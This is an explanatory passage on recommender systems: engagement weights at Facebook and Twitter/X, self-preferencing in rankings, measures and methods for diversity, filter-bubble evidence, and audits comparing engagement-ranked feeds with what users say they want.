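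The internal memos also show a commercial motive. According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), staff feared that people who had stopped interacting would eventually leave. The two motives are compatible, and an employee gave both in a training video.

Under MSI, a like earned one point. Any emoji reaction, whether love or anger, earned five, as did a reshare without text. A significant comment or message earned 30, and multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends or strangers. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives a range of 15 to 30 points for comments, depending on length, and none for a comment of a single character. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook gave reactions five points because it thought they showed that a post had made a greater emotional impression than a like would.

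The change worked by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but that the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. In surveys that summer, however, many users said that their feeds had got worse.

In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was now spreading furthest. He cited a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. At 15 points each, the comments alone would have counted as much as 240,000 likes.

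Peretti had a stake in this, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own data scientists reached much the same conclusion. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and wrote in memos that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Political parties told Facebook's researchers that they had adapted to the new formula. One party in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%, and attributed the rise to the formula. Parties have a reason to blame others for their tone, so the Polish figure is weak evidence of how much the formula changed politics. The memos are stronger evidence of what it rewarded, because the data scientists had no obvious reason to make their employer look bad.

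A/B tests on users would have missed most of this. A party or publisher writes for its whole audience, so when its posts become nastier, the control group sees them too, and the difference between the groups understates the effect.

Staff proposed several repairs, including weakening a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to share it or comment on it. In early tests, this reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for civic and health information. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. According to Stepanov's memo, he was open to testing this, but the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". That condition was a limit of the kind described above, but it protected engagement.

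The *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook also cut the weight of the angry reaction in stages, setting it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence and were just as active overall, so in this case at least, the feared trade-off did not exist. In August 2021 Facebook also said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

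The data scientists' memos claimed only that the formula rewarded divisive posts, but Facebook's public replies addressed a broader charge. Andy Stone, a spokesperson, correctly said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding the data scientists' point. He said that people will exploit any optimisation, and that for sensitive subjects such as politics the drawbacks of engagement measures had outweighed the benefits. In a statement reproduced by Canal Meio, another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the aim of MSI had not changed and that the company kept refining the formula in response to research and feedback.

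### The weights Twitter published

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls Twitter's 2023 release the first time a major social media platform had made its engagement formula public. Twitter changed the weights in the formula often and so stored them separately from the code, which meant that publishing them took a separate, deliberate step.

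The table compares some of them with the weights X published in August 2026. The 2023 figures come from Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Negative feedback (2026: "not interested") | −74 | −43.2 |
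| Report | −369 | −234 |

In 2023, a reply that the post's author engaged with had an even higher weight, 150 times that of a like. The 2023 and current terms for negative feedback are not quite comparable, because the 2023 term also covered blocking and muting, which X now predicts separately.

The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that this particular viewer will take the action, not by the number of people who have taken it. It is therefore a misreading of the 2026 weights to say that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5), as some people have. If the chance of a report is one in 10,000, the report term takes 0.023 off the score, while a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05. Rare actions need large weights to have any influence. Twitter's documentation said the company originally set the weights so that each term contributed about equally on average, and had since adjusted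 them to improve the platform's own measures.

The order of posts depends on the ratio between weights. According to Mick, X raised the penalty for "not interested" four times between August and early December 2026, taking its weight from −43.2 to −55.72. But the weight of a like also rose, to 0.708. A predicted "not interested" therefore offsets 79 predicted likes, compared with 86 in August, so the penalty has become slightly smaller relative to likes.

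Narayanan approved of two features of the 2023 formula. It gave negative feedback a high weight, which gave people some control over their feeds, and it seemed to ignore how long someone paused over a post. Counting that time can reward posts that people stare at but don't like. X has since started counting viewing time. Its August code adds 0.004 to a post's score for every predicted second of viewing, so 125 predicted seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

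In any weighted sum, enough of one reaction makes up for the absence of another, a weakness that better weights can't fully fix. Li and Gao argue that this helps unreliable sources. They compared posts about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement. Replies accounted for 33% of the replies, reposts and quotes on posts that linked to low-credibility sites, and 46% on posts that linked to high-credibility ones.

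They then rebuilt the 2023 ranking system, simulated how posts would spread under it and tried 2,083 sets of weights. Three-quarters of these shifted exposure further towards the low-credibility posts, and X's cut in the reply weight made no clear difference. It worked better to add a gate, which scales down a post's whole score when the model predicts few replies and quotes, so that a post cannot score highly on likes and reposts alone. At moderate settings, the gate reduced the low-credibility posts' share of exposure by 5% to 8%, with no loss of predicted engagement.

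The idea is easy to try, but the result depends on treating a reply as a sign of thought. Facebook's staff criticised their own formula partly because it rewarded comments, many of which were furious. The simulation also starts from posts people had already written, so it can't show what happens once posters learn they need replies to pass the gate.

### When revenue changes the order

A platform can also build revenue aims into the ranking by multiplying the whole score. Bekavac and Mayer found that Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for people who followed them and by two for everyone else. For a follower, a subscriber's post with a score of 0.30 would have risen to 1.20 and ranked above any post with a lower final score. Narayanan warns that doubling a post's score does not mean doubling its reach, and that only Twitter could have measured the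 effect. By 2025 the platform no longer applied the multipliers, but its ranking model still received the author's paid status as an input, and outsiders can't see how much that affects the ranking.

A shop can also favour its own goods. *Amazon Puts Its Own "Brands" First Above Better-Rated Products* (Jeffries and Yin, 2021), an investigation for the news site The Markup, examined 3,492 popular Amazon searches. Amazon's own brands and exclusive products made up about 6% of the products but took first place about 20% of the time. Amazon replied that it does not favour its store brands in search and that some of the listings were "merchandising placements", not search results, although the two looked much alike to shoppers.

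*Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) used a browser extension to record what a panel of shoppers saw. Amazon's brands ranked above products with similar observable features, and their advantage was 30% to 60% as large as that of sponsored products. Unrecorded differences in quality could explain part of the gap, but the comparison makes it less likely that Amazon's brands rank highly simply because they are good.

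Trivago, a hotel comparison site, highlighted one offer for each hotel, using an algorithm that gave significant weight to how much the booking site would pay for a click. In 2020 the Federal Court of Australia found that the highlighted offer was more expensive than another available offer in 66.8% of listings, and that these highlighted offers often had no other quality that made them more attractive. Trivago appealed and lost, and in 2022 the court fined it A$44.7 million.

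For music the evidence is thinner. Spotify has told artists that songs in Discovery Mode, which promotes songs in exchange for lower royalties, gain on average 50% more saves and 44% more additions to listeners' playlists in their first month. Those figures don't show that listeners benefit, because a song that plays more often will collect more saves even if people like it no better than the song it replaced. *Playlisting Favorites* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel, 2021) used a sharper method, testing whether songs that Spotify's editors ranked equally on its New Music Friday playlists in 2017 were equally successful afterwards. Songs from independent labels did worse than their rank implied, so the editors had favoured them over songs from the major labels, which many in the industry suspected of getting special treatment. That study covered playlists compiled by people, before Discovery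 Mode existed. To measure how much, if at all, the scheme harms listeners, Spotify would have to switch the promotion off for a random group and compare how often they skip or save the replacement songs with how often other listeners skip or save the promoted ones.

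## Setting and measuring diversity

The value formula scores each item separately, so near-identical clips of one goal can fill the top of Ana's feed unless a later step rearranges the list. How much variety a service should add at that step depends on which kind of diversity it wants. Researchers use the word for at least five things, and one can rise while another falls.

### Five meanings and their measures

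The simplest kind of diversity is variety within one list. It can be measured by averaging the distance between every pair of items, where distance is 1 minus similarity. If a list contains two football clips with a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to a cooking video, the distances are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and the average is 0.63. For three football clips, each pair with a similarity of 0.9, the average would be 0.1.

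Shannon entropy is the usual measure of how varied one person's consumption is over time. To calculate it, one multiplies each category's share of the person's viewing by the natural logarithm of that share, adds up the results and reverses the sign. Someone who watches only football has an entropy of 0, a 70/30 split between two categories gives 0.61, and an even split gives 0.69. Entropy ignores how similar the categories or items are. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* that it gives the same score to someone who alternates between two Beatles songs and someone who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. They prefer to represent songs as embeddings and measure how close a person's songs lie, on average, to the centre of that person's listening. They call people whose songs are tightly clustered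 specialists and those whose songs are scattered generalists.

The difference between two people can be measured by how little their consumption overlaps. The Jaccard index measures this overlap by dividing the number of items both people have consumed by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If Ana and a neighbour have each watched ten videos and four are the same, the index is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25.

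The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly attention is spread across creators or items. It is 0 when all of them get equal audiences and approaches 1 when a single one gets the entire audience.

The range of viewpoints is the hardest to measure. A simple measure is the share of posts that come from sources on the other political side, so eight such posts out of fifty make 16%. But an outlet's general leaning is a poor guide to any single article. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) instead uses an article's frame, meaning the aspect of an issue that it emphasises, such as cost or public safety. This led to more recommendations with perspectives new to the reader, but slightly reduced personalisation.

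*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how the measures can diverge. Four people each play a different one of four songs, A, B, C and D. A recommender system then leads all four to play A and B.

| Measure | Before | After | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each person's listening | 0 | 0.69 | Higher |
| Overlap between any two people | 0 | 1 | Lower |
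| Gini coefficient across the songs | 0 | 0.5 | Lower |

Each person now hears more variety, but everyone hears the same songs, and two of the songs have no listeners left. Real listening can also be more diverse in one way and less diverse in another. *Follow the guides* (2021) compared people's streaming histories with the output of popular French radio stations. The stations were usually more repetitive but often played more songs by less popular artists.

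### Why scoring items separately narrows a list

Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, imagined a viewer who watches romance films 70% of the time and action films the other 30%. A system that ranks films by how likely she is to watch them can fill her whole list with romance. In *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) trace this to how researchers usually measure accuracy, which is to count every film on the list that she would like, even though she will watch only one at a time.

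Suppose a viewer wants romance on 70% of evenings and action on the rest, and any film in the genre she wants that evening has a 50% chance of suiting her. If the recommender doesn't know which genre she wants, a romance film has a 35% chance of suiting her and an action film has a 15% chance.

| List of ten films | Average number that suit her | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 romance | 3.5 | 70% |
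| 7 romance, 3 action | 2.9 | 96% |
| 6 romance, 4 action | 2.7 | 97% |

Suppose a viewer wants a romance film on seven evenings in ten and something else on the other three. An all-romance list contains more suitable films on average than a mixed list, but it is useless on those three evenings, and its tenth romance film adds almost nothing on the other seven. A system designed to offer at least one good film each evening would therefore choose a mixed list without a separate diversity rule.

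How mixed the list should be depends on how much films of the same genre differ in value to her. Under Peng and colleagues' formulas, the best long list is about 60% romance if the films' values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. With an exponential distribution, where high values are steadily rarer, it is exactly 70%. In one case where a few films are vastly better than the rest, it is 84%, because it is worth continuing to look for another great romance. Under the model, the best list can even give more space to the category a person is less likely to want. Shops, for example, give ice cream much more space than milk, although fewer customers buy it, because people are fussier about ice cream, while nearly any carton will do for someone who wants milk.

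The researchers claim to explain only part of the trade-off. Their argument is strongest where people use one or two items from a list, as with films or job candidates. It is weaker for a feed where Ana watches forty clips in a row, since she benefits from every good clip. Repetition may still bore her, which the model does not account for.

Tests on recorded data also suggest that more diversity doesn't always mean less accuracy. In *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems*, Zhou, Kuscsik and colleagues (2008) combined a method aimed at accuracy with one aimed at diversity and improved both on three datasets. *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) examined a method that can be adjusted to favour either one. On some data a gain in one meant a loss in the other, but on two shopping datasets they sometimes rose or fell together.

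### Three ways to vary a list

Maximal marginal relevance builds the list one item at a time. For each remaining candidate it computes

score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already chosen

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on relevance. Suppose a football clip is in first place. The candidates for second place are another football clip, with a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first, and a cooking video, with a relevance of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.1.

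| Weight on relevance (λ) | Football | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.595 − 0.27 = 0.325 | 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 − 0.09 = 0.675 | 0.54 − 0.01 = 0.53 |

The cooking video takes second place when the weight on relevance is 0.7, and the football clip takes it at 0.9. The choice changes at about 0.76. If the cooking video is second, the football clip can still take third. At a weight of 0.7, the football clip scores 0.325, while a second cooking video with a relevance of 0.55 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first scores only 0.115.

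A determinantal point process scores a whole set of items at once. It represents each item as an arrow whose length is the item's quality, with similar items pointing in nearly the same direction. The score of a pair is the square of the area the two arrows span, which is large when both are long and point in different directions. This equals q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²), where q₁ and q₂ are the qualities and s is the similarity. In the example above, with relevance as quality, the first football clip contributes the same factor to either pair, so only the remaining factors matter. These come to 0.85² × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.14 for the second football clip and 0.60² × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.36 for the cooking video, so the pair with the cooking video scores much higher.

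For longer lists, area becomes volume, and the score depends on the similarities among all the items, whereas maximal marginal relevance uses only the closest match. This takes more computation. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) reports a ten-day live test on about 400,000 users. A version with personal quality scores raised the business's measure of diversity by 12.1%, and a version that gave every item the same quality raised it by 14.6%, as expected when only similarity counts. The paper describes a trade-off between diversity and relevance.

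Steck proposed calibration, which matches the list to a person's mix of interests. For the film viewer, seven of the ten recommendations would be romance and three action. A program can do this by subtracting a penalty from a list's total score when its proportions differ from those in her history. This keeps a dominant interest from crowding out a minor one, such as Ana's tents. But calibration also copies the past, so if a person's feed has offered only romance, their history will contain only romance, and so will a perfectly calibrated list.

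### Popular and niche tastes

Variety also helps a system learn what a person likes, but a system that maximises engagement may never explore those preferences. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a service that shows two items at each visit. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody, apart from random variation. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few people and −1 to the rest, so their average value is zero.

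Suppose one person in ten is a fan of niche items and values them at 9. Under the model's choice formula, 84% of people pick something when both items are popular. Replacing one popular item with a niche one raises that share to almost 100% among fans but lowers it to 76% among everyone else, so the average falls to 78%. Engagement counts a fan's choice but not how much more the fan enjoyed the item. If fans are rare enough, showing popular items forever maximises engagement, and the service never finds out who the fans are.

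The paper's alternative shows one item of each kind, and goes back to two popular items if a person's choices make it less likely than at the start that they are a fan. The cost depends on how far ahead the company looks:

| Value of the next visit relative to this one | Change in engagement | Change in benefit to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

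The size of these gains depends on the assumption that very few people love the niche items and that those few love them enormously. They get all of the benefit, while everyone else gets slightly worse lists for a while. More generally, a little variety early on hardly reduces engagement on an established service, because the service can stop adding variety once it has learned enough.

### How retraining can make people more alike

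Suppose Ana and a neighbour both like baking but have little else in common. The system shows them the same videos, and each watches some partly because they are at the top of the screen. The log then contains more shared behaviour than their tastes alone would produce. The next model treats the two as more similar and shows them even more of the same videos.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user chose one item, influenced by their own preferences and the item's place in the list. They compared four common methods, including matrix factorisation, with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on users' true tastes.

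When the system was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than they would have with ideal recommendations, but the effect faded. When it was retrained every round, all four methods made users more alike than the ideal did, and the excess kept growing even though the items did not suit users correspondingly better. Users who benefited least from their recommendations tended to be those who had grown most similar to their nearest match. Matrix factorisation and a method that matched items by their tags made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation spread consumption less evenly across items.

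In a preliminary test, a correction similar to inverse-propensity weighting made users less alike and served them better. Real people change their minds and find things outside the app, so the simulation shows how the feedback loop can work, but not how strong it is on any actual service.

There is better evidence that a short-lived change in behaviour can alter a live feed. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a "sleep reminder" campaign that a short-video platform ran to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%. Luo attributes this to the popularity of the campaign's content, which led the system to learn from the extra viewing and change what it recommended. The effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. Revealing a demand the system had missed is different from making people more alike, but both depend on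 a model that learns from behaviour it helped to produce.

### Experiments at Spotify and Netflix

Holtz and colleagues report an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app offered each of them a shelf of ten podcasts. One group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country. For the other group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each user's demographic details and the music they listened to.

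Personal recommendations raised podcast streams by 28.9%, from about 77 to 99 per 1,000 people, because more people tried a podcast. Among those who played at least one, people in the personalised group each listened to a narrower mix of podcasts, with entropy across the 13 categories 11.5% lower. They also had less in common with each other, scoring 6% higher on a measure of how much listeners differed.

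The 11.5% figure doesn't isolate the effect of the personal shelf, because that shelf attracted extra listeners who may have had narrower tastes to begin with. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either shelf. Entropy fell in this group too, by 0.07. But these people also played slightly fewer podcasts, which could explain some of the fall, since playing fewer podcasts leaves less room for variety. The data also cover only two weeks of people first trying podcasts, which is weak evidence about settled habits.

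*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) found the reverse pattern in an experiment on 1.1 million users at a large North American retailer. The experiment used recommendations of the "customers who bought this also bought" type. According to Holtz and colleagues, the variety of each person's purchases stayed the same or rose, while sales as a whole became less diverse. The two studies used different algorithms and measures, and the baseline probably matters as well. Replacing a list of hits with a personal list is likely to spread attention, whereas adding recommendations to a shop that had none can steer many customers to the same products.

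The largest recent experiment supports the first half of that explanation. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) compared Netflix's February 2025 recommender system with a version that received every improvement made over the next 60 days, in a test of 8.56 million subscribers. They measured concentration as the sum of the squares of all titles' shares, which gives the most popular titles the most weight. With the improvements, concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Viewing time rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2%.

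The gains went mainly to titles between the 50th and 95th percentiles of popularity. The bottom half gained little, probably because those titles generate too little data for even a good model to find their audience. All the researchers worked for Netflix, and none of the changes was meant to increase diversity. The result therefore shows that better prediction can spread attention across more titles, but not what would happen if Netflix deliberately traded some accuracy for variety.

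In two other company tests from 2026, engagement and variety also rose together. At Kuaishou, the method in *ConAlign* (2026) raised the number of daily users by 0.069% and a diversity measure by 0.097%. On a short-video platform with about 100 million users, the method in *NEXT* (2026) raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos shown by 0.51%. Both methods also changed how the system found relevant videos, so neither test isolates the effect of variety.

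*Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) tested variety more directly. Pinterest, an image-sharing service, redesigned part of its interface in six countries to balance the skin tones in suggested content. Engagement with previously under-represented content rose by 15%, and overall activity did not change.

### Do people live in filter bubbles?

A filter bubble is a feed that personalisation has narrowed until a person sees mostly what they already like or agree with. The term comes from a 2011 book by Eli Pariser. The idea combines a claim about what systems show people with a claim about how this affects them, and the evidence for the first claim is stronger.

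In music, Anderson and colleagues analysed a month of listening by over 100 million Spotify users. For the vast majority, songs chosen by algorithms and curated playlists were less diverse than those they chose themselves. Users whose listening broadened over a year also shifted away from such recommendations. This fits the idea of a "filter bubble", but people may also turn to recommendations when they want more of the same. *Follow the guides* found that algorithms and human editors could push listening in opposite directions, depending on the type of user, and suggested "filter niches" as a milder term than "filter bubble".

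The Tech Transparency Project's *YouTube's Filter Bubble Problem is Worse for Fox News Viewers* describes a test in which the campaign group's researchers clicked through hundreds of videos. After they watched Fox News or MSNBC, YouTube kept suggesting videos with the same political slant, more strongly for Fox. Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers on a study that Brown (2024) reported in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, said that someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than people typically watch there. Both findings can be true, because a feed may repeat one side's videos and still be milder than what committed viewers look for themselves.

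The evidence that such feeds change opinions is weaker. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. More partisan recommendations did not detectably polarise their attitudes. But participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to Penn CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of years of daily use. Longer tests, such as one in which Facebook showed people less from like-minded sources, belong with the evidence on political division. Rabbit holes that lead towards harmful material need separate tests.

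### When more variety does not help

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical model of two million Netflix users, checked against a real experiment, to estimate the effects of other recommender systems. Random recommendations, an extreme way to add variety, would cut engagement by 16% and barely increase the diversity of what people watch. A list of the most popular titles would cut engagement by 12% and make viewing much less diverse. These estimates suggest that variety only helps if people want to watch the added items.

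In a small study in *WatchLens* (2026), participants spent two days seeing suggestions from the same category as the video they were watching, and another two days seeing a mix drawn evenly from five categories. Half the participants started with each type. They watched for longer with the similar suggestions, which probably suit someone who is, for example, halfway through a series of guitar lessons. With the mixed suggestions, they went back to the main feed more often but were about equally likely to leave the site.

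People also differ in how much variety they want. In a one-week test on 540,000 users of Spotify's free version, Anderson and colleagues ranked the songs in playlists either by popularity or by closeness to a person's usual taste. Ranking by taste instead of popularity led specialists, who listen to a narrow range of music, to play 26% more songs. Generalists, who listen more widely, played only 10% more, and their skips rose more than those of specialists.

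The same researchers found that, among equally active listeners, generalists were up to 25 percentage points less likely than specialists to leave Spotify within a year. But a love of music could make people both listen widely and keep their accounts, in which case recommending jazz to a devoted metal fan would not make them more likely to stay. A service could test this by giving random groups different values of λ for a year and comparing how many people stay, with separate results for specialists and generalists.

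A wider range of viewpoints can make a list worse. If a feed has three accurate reports on a vaccine, replacing one with a false report from the other political side raises the share of opposing sources from zero to a third, but it doesn't improve anyone's understanding. A diversity target for news therefore needs a minimum standard of accuracy, which none of the five measures includes.

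## Checking engagement against what users say they want

A service can show someone varied, accurate recommendations and record that they used it for an hour without knowing whether they were glad to have spent the hour that way. Most platforms judge this by the time spent. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this would be a mistake even for a company that cared only about its users' happiness, because people often do things in the moment that they don't want on reflection. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away, though refilling it would probably have been right if it had held salad.

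### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The paper's model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. The model counts only what the reflective self gains as a benefit to the user.

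In a simplified example, use can rise while the benefit to the viewer falls. Suppose each video of one kind has a 50% chance of leading to another. A session then lasts two videos on average (1 ÷ (1 − 0.5)), and if each is worth 1 to the viewer, the session is worth 2. With a second kind of video, the chance is 90%, so a session lasts ten videos on average, but each is worth only 0.1 and the session is worth 1. An A/B test would show the fivefold increase in use but not that the viewer gets half as much out of it.

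The full model also counts the viewer's time. It describes content by its value to the reflective self (v), the chance after each item that the reflective self wants another (q), and its "moreishness" (p), which is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The time each item takes would be worth W if the viewer spent it on something else. The averages for a session are then

items watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

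net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the viewer wanted. The second covers those they went on watching after they'd had enough, which cost them time and gave them nothing. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, so the viewer wants two videos per session:

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
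| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would have a net benefit of −5, so the viewer never opens the app. A company that kept raising moreishness would see sessions lengthen at every step until the viewer suddenly quit, and sessions would be longest when the app was worth nothing to the viewer. Retention is a late warning sign in this model, because at a moreishness of 0.75 the viewer has lost three-quarters of the original benefit and still comes back.

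Moreish content isn't always bad. If the videos that hook people are also the ones they enjoy most, session length and benefit can rise together for a while. Engagement can also mislead when no impulse is involved. Someone mending a tap might sit through five confusing videos because the app didn't show them the one clear one. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

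A company can't tell from session lengths alone whether its videos are valuable or just hard to stop watching, but a few survey questions would help. If viewers say they wanted to watch two videos but watched five, the three extra ones imply a moreishness of 0.75 (3 ÷ (1 + 3)). The company could also ask people after sessions of different lengths how worthwhile the time was. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the videos are probably valuable but hard to stop watching. In a summary of the paper, Raghavan (2022) suggests turning off autoplay to see which kinds of video people then watch less, which doesn't require a survey.

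The model cannot show how large the problem is on any real service. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to expect it to be common. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgments, so they are easier to predict, and a system trained on prediction will tend to favour them. This argument does not measure the gap, which requires comparing the two kinds of preference for the same people and the same posts.

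### An audit of Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American users of Twitter in February 2023. They needed no help from the company's staff, and the supplement to their preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives enough detail for others to repeat the procedure on any service that offers both a ranked and a chronological feed:

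1. Recruit regular users. These participants used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.
2. Collect both feeds at the same time. A browser extension saved the first ten posts of each person's ranked feed, with a cover over the page so that nobody read them early. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts the person followed. They left out ads.
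3. Mix the posts at random, and show any post that appears in both feeds only once. On average, 2.35 of the ten posts did.
4. Ask the same questions about every post. How angry, sad, anxious or happy does its author seem, and how does it make the reader feel? If it is political, which way does it lean, is it hostile to the other side, and does it change how the reader feels about the left and the right? Does the reader want to see posts like it on Twitter (yes, indifferent or no)?
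5. Add a few posts whose political leaning is obvious, and discard the answers of anyone who gets them wrong.
6. Average each person's answers for each feed, subtract one average from the other, and average the differences across people. Dividing by the SD for the chronological feed gives an effect size.

Suppose Ana wants six of her ten ranked posts, doesn't want two and is indifferent to the rest. If a yes counts as 1, a no as −1 and indifference as 0, the ranked feed's average score is 0.4. If she wants five of her ten chronological posts and doesn't want two, that feed scores 0.3, so the difference between her feeds is 0.1. The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. People could take part up to four times, and the survey produced 1,730 usable sets of answers.

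| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
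| Wanting such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed. When asked, however, users liked the ranked feed only slightly better than the chronological one overall, and it made them a little happier as well as angrier. They preferred the political posts in the chronological feed to those the algorithm chose, whose writers seemed much angrier (0.75 SD).

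The anger was probably at least partly in the posts themselves, since the language model GPT-4 gave similar ratings when it answered the questions about the posts. The sample is a bigger concern, because participants were younger and more often Democrats than American Twitter users in general, and all of them were willing to install a browser extension for money. The answers about the other side also record only an immediate reaction to one post, so longer experiments are needed to test whether such reactions add up to a lasting change in attitudes.

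A later audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests where the mismatch may come from. The researchers studied 715 American users in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label posts by which of 19 basic values they expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared the results with how people ranked their own values. Scores ranged from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (the same order). Posts from the accounts people followed scored 0.30, so people had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values. The values that the ranking promoted among those posts scored −0.15. The mismatch was clear for Democrats (−0.23) but close to zero for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

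Some kinds of behaviour matched people's values much better than others. Among Democrats, reposts scored 0.41, likes 0.25 and replies −0.07. Among Republicans, the scores were 0.28, 0.22 and 0.06. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people often reply in order to argue, and that the feed then shows them more posts to argue with. The evidence on replies is limited, because the data contain only 961 actions by 149 people and few of these were replies. The result does fit what Facebook's staff found when their formula rewarded comments. X has since reduced the weight of replies relative to likes, which should weaken any such feedback loop.

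A person's values are not quite the same as their taste in posts. For example, someone who puts caring first may want to read about cruelty so they can do something about it. Milli and colleagues avoid this problem by asking users about each post directly.

### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues also used people's answers about some twenty posts each to test a feed based on stated preferences. They ranked each person's posts by whether the person wanted to see more like them, broke ties at random and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, weaker partisanship and less hostility than the one ranked by Twitter.

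Nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility, however, came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political posts that attacked the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A feed built this way could therefore be both more pleasant and more one-sided. The researchers point out that in earlier work on Facebook, by contrast, ranking by stated preference showed people less content from their own racial or religious group. People may therefore endorse their political loyalty on reflection, in which case asking them to reflect won't remove it.

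When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, hostile posts became much rarer and the feed did not tilt further towards the reader's own side. The test was also narrow, because about half of the twenty posts had reached the list through Twitter's engagement ranking. Readers might welcome civil posts from the other side, but the list may have contained few of them.

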